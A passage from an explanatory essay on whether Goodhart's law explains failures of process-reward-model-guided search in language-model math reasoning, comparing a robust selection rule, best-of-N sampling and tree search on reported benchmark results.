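For example, suppose B is 1, the search keeps two candidates, and the scores are 5.0, 4.9 and 4.5. The top two are nearly identical, and the third is unrelated to them. Keeping the top two gives 9.9 − √4 = 7.9, while keeping the first and third gives 9.5 − √2 = 8.1. The rule therefore keeps the first and third, so a mistake shared by the top two can't affect both of the candidates it keeps.

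This protects against a different problem from the one in the theorem. If all the candidates are unrelated, the penalty is B√m for every possible set, so the rule keeps the m highest scores, even when independent noise has pushed a dead end to the top. Joo and Klabjan say they treat the two kinds of error separately.

They tested the rule with two small language models from 2024 on four sets of problems, keeping up to 16 or 64 solutions in parallel. They report average gains of 17% to 35% over ordinary PRM-guided search, but their own table of results gives average gains of about 28%, 3%, 26% and 9% for the four combinations of model and budget. Most of this comes from two competition sets with only 30 problems each, where a rise from 4.4% to 8.9% counts as a gain of about 100%. The results on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, are more informative:

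| Language model | Solutions in parallel | Best finished answer | Ordinary guided search | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

The robust rule beat ordinary guided search in all four rows, by 0.6 to 4.4 points. That is a useful improvement for a method that needs no retraining and adds about 0.3% to the running time, but it is much smaller than the headline figures.

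### Searching or choosing among finished answers

The column for the best finished answer shows results for best-of-N sampling, where the PRM scores finished solutions. Ordinary guided search did worse than best-of-N in nine of the 16 comparisons in Joo and Klabjan's table, better in five and the same in two.

An earlier study found much the same. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared search methods on 23 sets of problems with a 7-billion-parameter model:

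| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At least one of 8 finished answers is right | 79.8% |
| Best of 8 finished answers, by final PRM score | 72.7% |
| Beam search, 4 partial solutions kept | 71.9% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote among 8 finished answers | 71.4% |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% |
| GBFS | 46.0% |

Beam search was not significantly worse than best-of-8, but it required more computation. Greedy search was significantly worse than best-of-8. Cinquin and colleagues also report that a previous study on seven sets of problems found that greedy search was generally worse than best-of-N.

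They attribute these results to the scores being less reliable for unfinished solutions. The correlation between a PRM score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-N uses the score only at the end, where it is most reliable, while a guided search uses the less reliable early scores to decide what the language model writes next.

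This explanation doesn't require Goodhart's law, because an unreliable early score would lead to poor choices even between two candidates. Demonstrating over-optimisation would require showing that results level off or fall as selection becomes stricter. The closest test is the comparison between 6 and 20 candidates per step, where accuracy was 71.6% with 6 and 71.2% with 20. This suggests that the extra selection didn't help, though there is no clear sign that it did harm.

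In Joo and Klabjan's results, quadrupling the budget improved ordinary guided search in all eight comparisons. But with either budget, the search kept a quarter of its candidates at each step, so the larger budget added candidates without making the selection stricter. The theorem shows that noise can make the search choose dead ends, but these experiments don't show how much of the poor performance comes from that effect.

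### Does the name explain anything?

One objection is that Goodhart's law is too broad to explain anything. Garrabrant, who proposed the four variants, wrote in *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the law "is not a single phenomenon". *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional Goodhart may not be what the law is about, since it seems to be only the error expected from an imperfect proxy. It also concedes that people may underestimate how large this error becomes among extreme cases, which would be a reason to keep the term.

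The objection has more force against broader uses. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) start from three errors in practically all machine learning: the model family is too limited, the data are finite, and training stops short of the optimum. These errors create a gap between intention and behaviour. They argue that nobody can distinguish this gap from the kind that leads to collapse under strong optimisation without describing it mathematically. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation, because nobody can tell in advance where the breaking point is.

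A gap alone is not enough to predict a collapse, however. Gaussian errors and power-law errors can have the same variance and lead to opposite results. For a compressed pattern database, an exhaustive check bounds the worst outcome in advance. Maier and colleagues have a stronger case for general-purpose systems, where nobody can list the possible situations or measure the true goal in each one.

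In the straight-line model of snow and travel costs, invoking Goodhart's law adds little to the explanation. The driver compares one prediction with a known cost of 1, on the same kinds of day as in training, so the decision involves no search through noisy options. But training did search all possible lines for the one with the lowest squared error, and that line leads to worse decisions than some others. Whether we call this regressional Goodhart or say the law doesn't apply, the decisions are worse because minimizing squared error leaves the line's errors where they change the driver's route.

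The law is more useful when it leads to a testable prediction. If selection causes a failure, giving the decision rule more candidates of the same quality should increase the overrating, and with heavy-tailed errors the true results should eventually get worse. If the estimator predicts the wrong statistic, as in the newsvendor problem, the failure will occur even with a single forecast and no selection. The variants also need different remedies. Shrinking noisy estimates helps with regressional errors, while training on states from the search helps with extremal ones. Neither remedy would help the shop that orders the average demand, because it needs a different loss.
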